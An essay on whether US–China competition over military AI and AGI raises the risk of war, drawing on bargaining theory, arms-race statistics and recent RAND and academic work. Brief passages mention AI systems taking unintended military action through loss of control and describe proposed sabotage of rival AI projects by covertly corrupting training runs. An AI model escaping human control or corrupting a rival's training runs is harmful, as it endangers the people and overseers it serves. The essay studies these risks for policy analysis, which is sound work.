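# Does military competition in AI make war more likely? The arguments and the historical record on unrest and conflict abroad

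## What is being claimed, and what must a reader know to judge it?

States are competing militarily over artificial intelligence (AI). Armed forces are buying AI-enabled weapons, a term that covers both systems that use AI to find, choose or attack targets and systems that advise the people who do. American politicians also speak of a race with China to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Some scholars of international relations think this competition makes war more likely. A separate worry is that if AI puts large numbers of people out of work, governments facing disorder at home may start conflicts abroad.

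The two worries need separate names because they rest on different mechanisms and evidence, and one could be right while the other is wrong.

### The competition claim and the diversion claim

The competition claim is that rivalry over military and advanced AI gives states reasons to start or escalate conflicts. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give a recent version in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They argue that a race to AGI would speed up the automation of warfare, leaving less time to think in a crisis. It would also leave governments unsure who is stronger and afraid that a rival is about to pull ahead. They are far from certain that this would end in war. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) as science fiction, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to picture either attacking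 the other over research that looks harmless. They also think China does not yet seem bent on racing.

The diversion claim is much older and did not originate with AI. It holds that governments facing unrest at home start conflicts abroad to turn attention elsewhere. A diversionary war is a conflict that a leader starts or escalates to gain politically at home. For AI to lead to war this way, it must first cause mass unemployment or disorder, the disorder must threaten the leader, the leader must pick a foreign quarrel, and the quarrel must grow into a war. Historians and political scientists can test the middle of that chain because many past governments have faced unrest. The first link is an economic forecast, which diplomatic history cannot settle.

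The claims are connected because AI could give a government both a motive for war and the means to fight it. Suppose automation removes millions of jobs, and the same technology lets an army send machines where it used to send soldiers. The government would then have a domestic reason to start a conflict and would lose fewer of its own people in the fighting.

Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak of RAND, a US policy research organisation, examine six ways AI could lead to war in a 2025 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*. AI could give a state a military or economic advantage large enough for its leaders to see new chances for aggression. Fear that a rival will gain such an advantage could tempt leaders into a preventive war. If AI reduced the lives and material lost in war, leaders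 could see less reason to avoid aggression. Economic and social upheaval could lead leaders to direct frustration at home towards other countries. An AI system could take unintended military action through an accident or a loss of control. And AI tools that advise leaders could give them wrong or very hawkish advice. The researchers conclude that none of these is likely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders tend to manage crises rather than escalate them, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and institutions, human oversight and crisis-management arrangements limit the risk further.

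That verdict is narrower than the article's title suggests. It covers only major wars that AI triggers directly, so it doesn't rule out AI causing smaller clashes or worsening a crisis that began over something else. It also relies on restraints that worked in the past. Slovic and Lin (2026) are more worried, and their concern is with present systems. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, they expect AI to amplify the blind spots of human decision-makers, speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis.

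A recent incident described in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) bears on the disagreement. CNN first reported in September 2026 that an analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to produce an intelligence report that spring. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and US forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. No war followed, but a human was operating the tool, and human oversight is one of the safeguards on the RAND list. The incident arose from an error rather than a motive for war, so it supports the competition claim only if competition is hurrying such tools into use, and it has no bearing on the diversion claim.

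### Why war is a puzzle

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon showed that a state's expectation of gaining more than it loses is not enough to explain why it goes to war. Both sides lose something by fighting, so whatever division of territory or influence a war ends in, both would have done better to agree on that division beforehand. An explanation of war therefore has to identify what stopped them from agreeing.

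The argument has a simple mathematical form. Two states, A and B, dispute something they can divide, such as a stretch of territory, and its whole value is 1. Write x for A's share, which leaves 1 − x for B. If they fight, A takes everything with probability p and gets nothing otherwise. Fighting costs A an amount cA and costs B an amount cB, on the same scale as the stake. Then:

- A expects p − cA from war, and so prefers any settlement in which x is greater than p − cA.
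- B expects 1 − p − cB from war, and so prefers any settlement in which 1 − x is greater than that, which is the same as x being less than p + cB.

Any share for A between p − cA and p + cB therefore leaves both sides better off than war would. This interval is the bargaining range.

Suppose A would win a war with probability p = 0.6 and fighting would cost each side 0.15. A expects 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.45 from fighting, and B expects 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25. Any settlement that gives A between 0.45 and 0.75 leaves both better off than a war would. The width of this bargaining range, 0.30, equals the two sides' combined costs of fighting. Lower costs narrow the range, so with costs of 0.05 each it runs only from 0.55 to 0.65, but some range remains as long as fighting costs anything.

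The costs in the model are relative to the stake, so a state that cares little about the territory has a high cA even if it expects light casualties. Fearon also needed three assumptions, none of which he considered especially strong: that there is some true probability of victory, that leaders do not enjoy gambling on all-or-nothing outcomes, and that the states can divide the thing in dispute. A sceptic would challenge the last assumption first, since two princes cannot share a throne. Fearon replied that states can usually pay each other or trade one issue against another, as when the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Where they cannot, he thought the obstacle was usually domestic politics rather than the nature of the thing in dispute.

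### Three ways bargaining fails

If a peaceful deal always exists, something must keep states from finding it or from keeping it. Three obstacles matter for AI.

One is **private information**, which is what a state knows about its own forces or willingness to fight that its rival does not. In the example, suppose A rightly believes it has a 0.6 chance of winning, while B has not seen A's new weapons and puts A's chance at 0.25. B will concede at most 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40, but A will accept nothing below 0.45. B cannot tell that a deal both would prefer to war still exists.

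A can't convince B just by saying it is strong, because a weak state would say the same thing and B knows it. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan could not persuade Russia to lower its estimate by talking. The Russians had no reason to believe boasts about the quality of Japanese troops, and explaining how Japan meant to win would have helped Russia stop it.

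AI seems likely to make this obstacle worse. Rendall and colleagues observe that nobody can count AI capability the way they count planes or missiles, and that the available tests of it are imprecise. Two governments could easily disagree about how AI affects the balance of power. Only some of that disagreement is private information in Fearon's sense. He would attribute different readings of the same evidence to limited reasoning, though the effect on bargaining is much the same.

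In a **commitment problem**, by contrast, both sides can see the deal but cannot trust each other to keep it. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers with no sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. States likewise have no authority above them to enforce a deal. If A wins with probability 0.8 when it strikes first but only 0.4 when B does, and costs are still 0.15, a settlement must give A more than 0.65 to keep it from attacking and less than 0.55 to keep B from attacking, which is impossible. With a milder first-strike advantage, 0.7 against 0.5, any settlement that gives A between 0.55 and 0.65 works. Fearon thought the milder case was more realistic, and that first-strike advantages add to other causes of war but seldom produce a war alone.

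Changes in power over time also create a commitment problem, because a state that will be much stronger in five years cannot bind itself today not to use that strength. Powell (2006) argued that large, rapid shifts in the distribution of power underlie several commitment problems that look unrelated, including first-strike advantages. The claim that AI competition makes war more likely depends most on this part of the theory, because fast AI progress might produce such a shift. But Rendall and colleagues allow that AGI might help states monitor arms control agreements and make binding promises, either of which would make a deal easier to keep.

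The model so far treats each state as a single person, which is wrong when **leaders' interests differ from their country's**. A president or a general may gain privately from war, for example by improving their chance of staying in office, while soldiers and citizens bear the losses. Fearon considered such explanations very important in practice but set them aside to study the others. The diversion claim depends on them entirely. Leaders may also act against their people's interests for reasons other than private gain. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay that applies Fearon's reasoning to very fast AI progress, adds that national pride may make leaders refuse to trade away sovereignty even when doing so would make their people safer.

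### Disputes, escalation and war

Much of the evidence on both claims is statistical, and most statistical studies count militarized interstate disputes rather than wars. The standard data set, Correlates of War's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)*, covers 1816 to 2014. It defines a dispute as a case in which one state explicitly threatens, displays or uses military force, short of war, against another state's government, officials, forces, property or territory. A naval vessel that fires warning shots can qualify. According to Game Theory 101's lecture *Militarized Interstate Disputes (MIDs)*, an earlier version of the data contained 2,586 disputes between 1816 and 2010, or about thirteen a year, and the vast majority ended within days. The yearly number has gone up over time, but the number per state has not.

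Escalation is a step up the scale from threatening force to displaying it, using it, and going to war. It can also mean bringing in more countries or using more destructive weapons.

Discussions of AI and war often need to refer to two kinds of attack that are easy to confuse. In a preventive war, a government attacks because it expects to be weaker relative to its rival later. In a preemptive attack, it strikes because it believes the other side is about to. A government that bombs a rival's data centres because it fears where the rival's AI will be in three years is acting preventively. If it fires because its warning system shows enemy missiles ready for launch, it is acting preemptively. A government considering a preventive attack has time to negotiate first, but one considering a preemptive attack may have only minutes.

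A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to feel safer make another feel less safe. A state that automates its air defences for protection may alarm a neighbour into doing the same. Writers on AI competition often argue directly from the security dilemma to war. Fearon objected to that step long before the debate about AI, arguing that two states can frighten each other into buying weapons for decades and still prefer a deal to a fight.

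An incentive to fight likewise need not lead to war. In the example, suppose A and B have settled on equal shares of 0.5, and AI then raises A's chance of victory from 0.6 to 0.8. War is now worth 0.65 to A, more than the 0.5 it holds, so A has an incentive to attack. But B would accept any division that gives A less than 0.95 rather than fight. The likely result is a threat, a few tense weeks and a new division that gives A perhaps 0.7. B loses a good deal, and there is a militarized dispute but no war. For war to break out, something else must go wrong. B might not believe that A has become so strong, or might fear that A will use each concession to demand the next.

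The events of July 1914 give this caution some support. European leaders apparently believed then that striking first would bring a very large advantage. Yet, as Fearon points out, they had lived at peace with the same military technology until that month. They began to worry about the advantage only late in the crisis, and even then they weighed it against the political damage of being seen to attack.

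A statistical study can show that unrest or an arms build-up leads to more disputes without showing that it leads to more wars. Evidence of more wars would be much more alarming.

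## Do arms races lead to war, and is military AI an arms race?

An arms race is an abnormally fast military build-up by two or more rivals in response to each other. Scholars have long disagreed about whether such build-ups cause wars or prevent them.

According to deterrence theory, arms races prevent wars. Attacking a well-armed state would do the attacker more harm, so there are more peaceful settlements that both sides would prefer to war. A state that lets a rival pull ahead in arms risks being attacked. This is the reasoning behind the old Latin advice that anyone who wants peace should prepare for war.

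According to the spiral theory, the same weapons make war more likely, because the security dilemma leads each government to respond to the other's purchases by buying more. As the build-up continues, distrust grows, politicians who favour force gain influence, and leaders have fewer ways to back down in the next dispute. New weapons may deter a government that wants to attack and frighten one that doesn't, so each theory could be right about a different kind of opponent, but governments often don't know which kind they face.

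### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit during the First World War, wrote the spiral down as a pair of equations. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, compares their influence on the study of arms races to that of supply and demand curves on the study of markets. If x is the level of arms in state A and y the level in state B, then:

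- yearly change in x = ky − ax + g
- yearly change in y = lx − by + h

Here k and l measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms. The terms a and b stand for what Richardson called fatigue, the burden of a state's own arms, which slows further buying. The constants g and h are grievances, positive for a dissatisfied state and negative for a contented one.

Suppose B adds 100 weapons and keeps them. A will build until the extra burden balances the extra fear, which happens once A has added 100 × k/a weapons. B then adds l/b weapons for each one A added. If both ratios are 0.5, A adds 50 weapons, B adds another 25, and the increases keep shrinking until the race levels off. If k/a is 2 and l/b is 0.8, A adds 200, B adds another 160, and each round is bigger than the one before. The race grows without limit whenever kl is greater than ab, so one very fearful state can drive it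 even if its rival reacts mildly.

Grievances do not appear in that condition, so two contented states can still race each other once their arms have passed a certain level. Richardson suspected that defensiveness causes much of what people blame on aggression.

Richardson tested the idea on Europe before 1914. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of university lecture notes, reproduces his figures. The combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. Spending grew faster as it rose, by £5.6 million in the first year and then by £10.1 million, £23.8 million and £50.3 million. Plotted against total spending, the four increases lie close to a straight line, as his equations predict. The line reaches zero growth at about £195 million. Richardson took this to be the amount of arming that could be offset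 by goodwill between the two alliances, which he measured by their trade. In 1909 the four countries were spending about £4 million more than that.

The fit is impressive for four data points, but it cannot show that the alliances were reacting to each other. Germany alone accounts for more than half of the final year's increase. As Smith points out, budgets would grow in the same way if arms makers and generals in each country were simply persuading their own governments to spend more. Later researchers fitted equations of this type to many pairs of rivals, but Smith concludes that they found only limited evidence of a stable pattern. India and Pakistan looked like an exception from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers.

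The equations also have no term for war. In a runaway race, arms grow without limit, and a critic told Richardson that this would naturally end in bankruptcy. Richardson described the equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think". He also noted that historians mention an arms race in connection with only 10 of the 84 wars between 1820 and 1929, so most wars evidently start without one. But this count can't show whether a race makes war more likely, which requires comparing disputes that followed a race with disputes that did not.

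### Counting the wars

Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, compared serious disputes between major powers that followed an arms race with those that did not. To identify arms races, he estimated how fast each side's military spending had been growing before the dispute and multiplied the two rates, so the score was high only if both sides were arming quickly. War broke out in 23 of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, but in only 3 of the other 71.

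Many researchers did not believe that the gap could be as large as 82% to 4%. Diehl (1983), in a reply also called *Arms Races and Escalation*, tried to reproduce the index and could not. Multiplying the two sides' growth rates might also have counted some one-sided build-ups as races, because a very high rate on one side can make up for a low one on the other. The most damaging problem was that Wallace had split the world wars into separate pairs of countries, so many of his 23 cases came from a single war.

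When Diehl recoded the major-power disputes of 1816 to 1970, most of the effect disappeared. War followed in 3 of 13 disputes with an arms race and 9 of 73 without one. If arms races made no difference, about 2 of the 13 would have become wars, so 3 is not unusual. But 13 disputes are too few to rule out a real effect, even one that doubled the chance of war.

Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to settle whether arms races lead to war by testing each of the competing measures of an arms race on each of the competing sets of disputes. She found a positive and statistically significant link with war in every combination. When she applied Diehl's measure to 257 disputes between major powers, war followed 14 of the 53 disputes that came after an arms race and 17 of the other 204.

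| Study | Wars after an arms race | Wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, one combination | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

If the disputes were independent of one another, chance alone would produce a gap as wide as Sample's about three times in 10,000. Disputes within the same world war are not independent, but she found that removing the contested pairs made little difference. She also found that many of the countries whose arms races Wallace and Diehl had both classed as harmless were at war with each other within five years. Her figures, the most useful of the three, suggest that disputes after an arms race are about three times as likely as other disputes to become wars, but that roughly three-quarters of them still do not.

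Other differences between the disputes might explain the gap. A quarrel over territory, for example, could both prompt a build-up and be harder to settle. *Military Buildups, War, and Realpolitik* (Sample 1998) accounted for the issue in dispute, the states' history of disputes, their defence burdens and the balance of power between them, and the link remained strong. Sample's *The Outcomes of Military Buildups* extended the work to minor states. It found that mutual build-ups raised the chance of escalation in disputes between two major states and between two minor states, but not between a major state and a minor one. The result for major states is the relevant one for the United States and China.

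All these studies start with disputes, which biases them against deterrence theory, because the quarrels that arming kept from becoming disputes never enter the data. *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) addressed this by first identifying arms races between strategic rivals, whether or not a dispute followed. Strategic rivals are pairs of states that see each other as threatening competitors, and the study covered 1816 to 1993. Rivals that raced had more disputes and more wars than those that didn't, whereas deterrence theory implies they should have had fewer disputes. Because all the pairs were already rivals, ordinary hostility is a less convincing explanation for the difference.

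*Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025), which used data on 161 countries over 75 years, seems to point the other way. It found that when a country spent more on its armed forces, its risk of conflict did not rise over the next few years. Ten years after a 12% increase, the risk was about 2% lower than average. This is a small change, since countries in the data were in conflict in 26% of years and a 2% fall brings that to roughly 25.5%. The fall also came mainly from civil conflicts. Spending had no discernible effect on conflict between states in these data, though a separate analysis of pairs of countries found some reduction when it also counted indirect conflict, such as backing the other side's enemies.

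Benmelech and Monteiro found no short-term rise, which is a problem for the spiral theory, especially because governments spend more when they see a war coming, and that should make spending look more dangerous than it is. But they did not study arms races. Even when they studied pairs of countries, they added the two budgets together, which doesn't distinguish two rivals racing each other from one country arming alone. The most natural reading of both sets of results is that military spending is not generally dangerous, but that fast, simultaneous build-ups by rivals are a warning sign of war.

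### Cause or symptom?

Arms races may precede wars without causing them, because governments buy weapons when they expect war. If arms races are only a symptom of hostility, stopping one would not change the risk of war. In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) responded to Sample's attempt to settle the debate. Their main complaint was that researchers still had to find out whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious.

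Sample answered in *Anticipating War?* (2016), a historical study of wars that grew out of territorial conflicts. She accepts that states anticipate war but thinks this matters less than it seems to, because they make their final preparations late, after relations have already deteriorated. On her account, even a serious territorial dispute is fairly unlikely to end in war unless governments take further steps that raise the risk, such as building up arms. So when a government expects war, the arms both sides bought years earlier may well be part of the reason.

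That is plausible, but hard to prove from history. Nobody can rerun the years before 1914 without the German and Russian build-ups. Statistical controls account only for hostility that researchers can measure, which excludes a government's private belief that war is coming. Gibler and colleagues tried to separate what causes disputes from what turns them into wars, and still found arms races linked to both. This makes pure coincidence less likely, but it doesn't show how much of the threefold difference would have vanished if the rivals had stopped arming. Stopping would probably have removed some of it, but a good deal less than all.

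Nuclear weapons make the older evidence harder to apply. Much of it comes from major powers before 1945, when a government could hope to win a great war and survive it. The United States and the Soviet Union then raced for decades without fighting each other directly, as deterrence theory would predict when war becomes enormously destructive. Sample herself reported in 2012 that nuclear weapons may reduce whatever instability arms races create. But they don't remove it, since India and Pakistan fought a limited war at Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons.

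The starting risk of war between two nuclear powers is probably much lower than the 8% in Sample's data, so it would still be small if it tripled. The starting risk would rise if AI made nuclear forces easier to find and destroy, as some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues fear it might.

### The case against calling it a race

These findings concern arms races, and military competition in AI may not be one. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that it isn't. He compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, which changed much more than armies, rather than to a weapon like a missile or a tank. He expects the largest long-term advantages to come from civilian uses that make a country richer.

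Scharre's main argument is that military spending on AI falls short of an arms race. He uses Wallace's definition, which requires abnormally fast growth in military spending by two or more rivals of similar strength, driven by competition between them. Defence budgets normally grow by 4% to 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10% and sometimes by 20% or 25%. Scharre accepts that the United States and China are close enough in strength, and compete closely enough, to qualify. But Bloomberg Government found only about $5 billion of AI research and development in the US defence budget for 2020, or roughly 0.7% of the total.

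That figure is six years old, but a newer one is not much higher. Rodriguez's summary of her later interview with Scharre, published by 80,000 Hours, puts AI at roughly 1% of the Pentagon's budget. In the interview, Scharre describes the rivalry with China as an "adoption competition". He says armies seldom win by getting a technology first or even by having the best version of it, and that working out how to use it matters most, as it did with tanks and aeroplanes.

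The budget argument is weaker than it looks. At 1% of the budget, military AI spending could double in a year and add only one percentage point to the budget's growth, so by this test no technology with so small a share could ever set off an arms race. Scharre's own examples of real races, the Anglo-German naval race and the US–Soviet nuclear race, each concerned one class of weapon. The comparable figure for AI would be the growth of military AI spending in both countries, which cannot be calculated from AI's share of one country's budget. A race would also take up only a small share of the budget in its early years.

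Military budgets leave out most AI investment, because private companies make it. Scharre thinks this counts against the word "arms", since most of that investment has nothing to do with weapons. Similarly, according to an article published by the Center for European Policy Analysis, profit drives the leading companies, and nobody agrees on which statistics would show who is ahead. Both points are fair, but armed forces can use technology that companies developed for civilian customers. A laboratory that trains a better language model to sell to offices may improve military intelligence work without the spending appearing in a defence budget.

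### The case for calling it a race

American officials readily call military AI a race. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, announced a strategy to "accelerate America's military AI dominance" and make every component of the armed forces "AI-first", as Peter Quaranto (2026) reports in an article for the Kroc Institute, a peace studies centre at the University of Notre Dame. Hegseth also said that military AI "is going to be a race" in which speed wins, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. He added that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend.

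American ambitions for civilian AI sound similar. In 2024 a congressional commission on relations with China recommended that the United States race to AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

Such statements are evidence of what the US government wants, but politicians also have domestic reasons to talk about a race. According to Lawfare, members of Congress and companies often cite competition with China as a reason to regulate American AI firms lightly. People who want less regulation can use this argument whether or not China is racing. Smith raised the same difficulty about the budgets before 1914, since spending that looked like a reaction to the enemy could have come from pressure inside each country.

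An arms race also requires at least two competitors. China is certainly automating its forces. Quaranto regards China and the United States as already racing to build advanced military AI, and he mentions a 2025 exercise at which China displayed four-legged "robot wolves" that can fire weapons. The robots show that China wants such weapons, but not how quickly it is buying them or whether it would buy fewer if the United States slowed down. Rendall and colleagues judge that China is not yet racing to build the most advanced AI.

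The competition is easiest to see where countries are already fighting. Russia and Ukraine have both reportedly used AI to guide drone swarms past air defences. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) argues that smaller wars like these are likely to speed up military AI competition among the great powers, because they show which systems work and spread knowledge of how to build them. In those cases the war caused the build-up, the reverse of what the spiral theory describes.

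American officials have announced that they intend to respond strongly to anything China does, which means a high k in Richardson's equations. Much less is known about l, China's reaction to the United States, and a runaway race depends on the product of k and l. Estimating that product would take several years of figures on military AI spending in both countries, and even then pressures at home, rather than reactions to the other country, could explain the figures.

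For now, "arms race" describes American intentions better than it describes anything a researcher could measure in both countries. Sample's 26% comes from build-ups large enough to show in total military spending, so applying it to a dispute between the United States and China because both are buying AI would be a mistake. The comparison would be much stronger if either country's total defence budget began to grow by 10% or more a year in response to the other's, whatever share went to AI.

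Competition can be dangerous without meeting Wallace's definition, as Scharre acknowledges. He prefers to call the situation a security dilemma, and he fears it could make wars faster and harder for both sides to control. He also worries that armed forces that believe they are in a race will deploy AI systems before testing them properly.

His example of skipped tests is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under pressure to meet a funding deadline, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem. That problem later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. The pressure did not come from a foreign rival, so the case shows only that armed forces will cut testing when they are in a hurry. A government that tells its officers they are in a race, and that speed wins, gives them another reason to hurry, whether or not the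 other side is racing.

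## Could a rival's lead in AI give a state reason to attack first?

A state that expects to fall behind a rival may start a preventive war, because the rival can't make a binding promise not to use its strength later. A small example shows how steep the decline has to be before this commitment problem leads to war.

### How steep a decline?

Suppose states A and B must divide a prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 in a few years. A would win a war today with probability p1. B is growing stronger, so A's chance later will be only p2. A war today decides who gets both prizes, and fighting it reduces A's payoff by c.

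- If A fights today, it expects 2·p1 − c.
- If A keeps the peace, it gets at most 1 today, because B has nothing more to give. Later, B will concede only about what A could win by fighting then, which is p2. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + p2.

A prefers war if 2·p1 − c is greater than 1 + p2.

| | p1 | p2 | c | War today | Best peace | A prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep decline, cheap war | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | war |
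| Mild decline, cheap war | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 | peace |
| Steep decline, costly war | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 | peace |

If A faces a steep decline and war would do little damage, A will attack even if B hands over everything it has today. The more destructive war represents one between nuclear powers, and in that case A does not attack even if it expects to have no chance of winning later. The condition also rules out an attack by any state whose chance of winning today is 50% or less, however far it expects that chance to fall.

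The example assumes that both sides know the odds, that B will rise unless A fights, that a victory stops the rise for good, and that A has no cheaper way of stopping it. The assumption most likely to fail for AI is that today and the future matter equally. If A expects its decline to be permanent, the future might count five times as much as today. War in the costly case is then worth 6 × 0.7 − 0.5 = 3.7 and peace only 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2, so A attacks. A would choose peace if the war cost it more than 2.2. A nuclear war might well cost that much, but it would deter A's leaders only if they believed it was worse than permanent subordination.

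### What leaders would have to believe

RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) applied this kind of reasoning to AGI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Their framework, which Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430* from the published version, has four variables. The first is the expected shift in power, which corresponds to the gap between p1 and p2. The others are how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is coming anyway. Leaders who expect conflict see little value in peace today, since it only postpones the war to a worse time.

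They find the pressure greatest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, that the change will be fast, and that the first country's lead will last. If AI instead spreads slowly through economies and armies, a country that is behind has time to catch up. According to RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage*, some economists think rivals would imitate and invest until an early lead disappeared, while others think AGI could let the leader make its lead permanent.

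Burdette and Demelash analysed three scenarios and judged the probability of war low in absolute terms, but concluded that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The two-period example suggests why. A state that already has AGI may have a high chance of winning now and has seen what the technology can do, while a state trying to prevent a monopoly would have to start a war over technology that nobody has built yet.

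Leaders' beliefs about AGI may matter more than what it can really do. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on exercises in which participants advised the US government on a sudden AGI crisis. Those who thought AGI would give the first country to develop it a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response. That need not have meant an attack, and it is much easier to be bold in an exercise than in a real crisis. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, concludes from this RAND work that explaining to leaders how powerful AI may become could itself make war more likely.

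Uncertainty about a rival's progress in AI can make leaders less likely to attack, or more. Few would risk a catastrophic war over a forecast that half their advisers dismiss. But a government that cannot see how far its rival has got may attack as a precaution. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014), which Burdette and Demelash cite, showed that the threat of a preventive war would deter a state from arming if everyone could see it doing so. War happens when a state might be arming in secret, so the state attacked may not be arming at all. The paper's example is Iraq, which the United States invaded in 2003 and found to have no nuclear weapons programme. AI progress is largely software, so it is much easier to hide than a uranium plant.

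### Sabotage as a deterrent

Some writers want to use the threat of attack to keep the peace. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that no great power can tolerate a rival's bid for superintelligence, because the rival could either dominate everyone else or lose control of what it built. They expect other states to sabotage such a project before it is finished, and they expect the threat of sabotage to deter governments from trying. They call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the AI powers.

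The sabotage they describe would escalate from spying to covert interference, such as hackers secretly corrupting a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. Open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants would come next, followed by missile strikes on data centres, though they think missiles would probably be unnecessary. Data centres would be hard to protect. Burying one could make it take three to five times as long to build and raise its cost to several hundred billion dollars, and saboteurs could still reach it during construction.

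If they are right, the two-period example leaves out A's best choice, which is a cyberattack that stops B's rise. A would lose far less from such an attack than from a war, so it might never need to fight, even when it faces a steep decline.

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, the RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that the threat would work. Mazarr restates their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Neither could be sure enough of the other's progress to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold at which to strike. A state that reached superintelligence before the attack came might be able to prevent it, so both sides would have a reason to hurry, and each would watch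 the other with something close to paranoia.

The first objection applies much more to missiles than to hacking, the method Hendrycks and colleagues prefer. The missing threshold is a bigger problem for them, because deterrence depends on both sides knowing what will provoke an attack. In Debs and Monteiro's terms, the threat keeps the peace only if the dangerous investment is visible. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes the same point. Hendrycks and colleagues propose remedies, including inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report violations without revealing trade secrets. But rivals who could agree on such inspections would already have solved much of the problem the threats are meant to solve.

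Mazarr also thinks the comparison with the Cold War is wrong, because the two situations work in opposite ways. The threat of mutual destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas this proposal depends on both being ready to do so. He would rather have the two governments promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and disperse, hide and harden data centres so that such attacks would probably fail. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the AI industry more resilient, as do Burdette and Demelash.

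Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree to leave their data centres exposed rather than harden them, just as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. Hardening seems the better long-term policy, because a rival has little to gain by attacking something it can't destroy. But they have a point that hardening takes years, and a rival that sees it under way may decide to strike before it is finished. Hardening done slowly and visibly could therefore create the pressure to strike that it was supposed to remove.

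### Nuclear weapons and the speed of AGI

All of this assumes that AGI would greatly change who could defeat whom. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon doubts that it would do so between nuclear powers. He argues that to escape nuclear retaliation, a state would need either to destroy all its enemy's nuclear weapons at once or to build a nearly perfect defence against them.

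To disarm a nuclear rival, an attacker would have to find its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of warheads, and hit them all at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or move weapons at random, which no intelligence could predict. A perfect missile shield would be even harder to build, and an enemy could get around it by smuggling bombs into the country the way gangs smuggle drugs.

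Fearon thinks that even enormous economic growth would not let one nuclear power conquer another. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. If he is right, p2 stays high where survival is at stake, because a nuclear power that loses the AI race can still protect itself, and war would still be enormously destructive.

Rendall and colleagues object that Fearon is too quick to discount superintelligence because it is hard to imagine. They point out that viruses were hard to imagine before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. The comparison is a fair warning against certainty, but it doesn't show how a disarming strike would work. They also make the more practical point that leaders might fear such a strike anyway. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the same volume as Fearon, also distinguishes what AGI could do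 from what leaders expect it to do, according to the volume's editors.

Fearon also accepts that smaller wars are possible, since better targeting could help a state seize territory that its opponent would not risk nuclear war to defend. One of his examples is a Chinese attack on Taiwan that begins by disabling American forces in the region.

Sarah Kreps, another contributor, argues that reaching AGI faster could make the world safer. She thinks the dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when governments cannot tell what their rivals have or intend. If progress were quick, and visible through published tests and the size of computing facilities, governments would have to guess less. AGI could then help them predict how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions.

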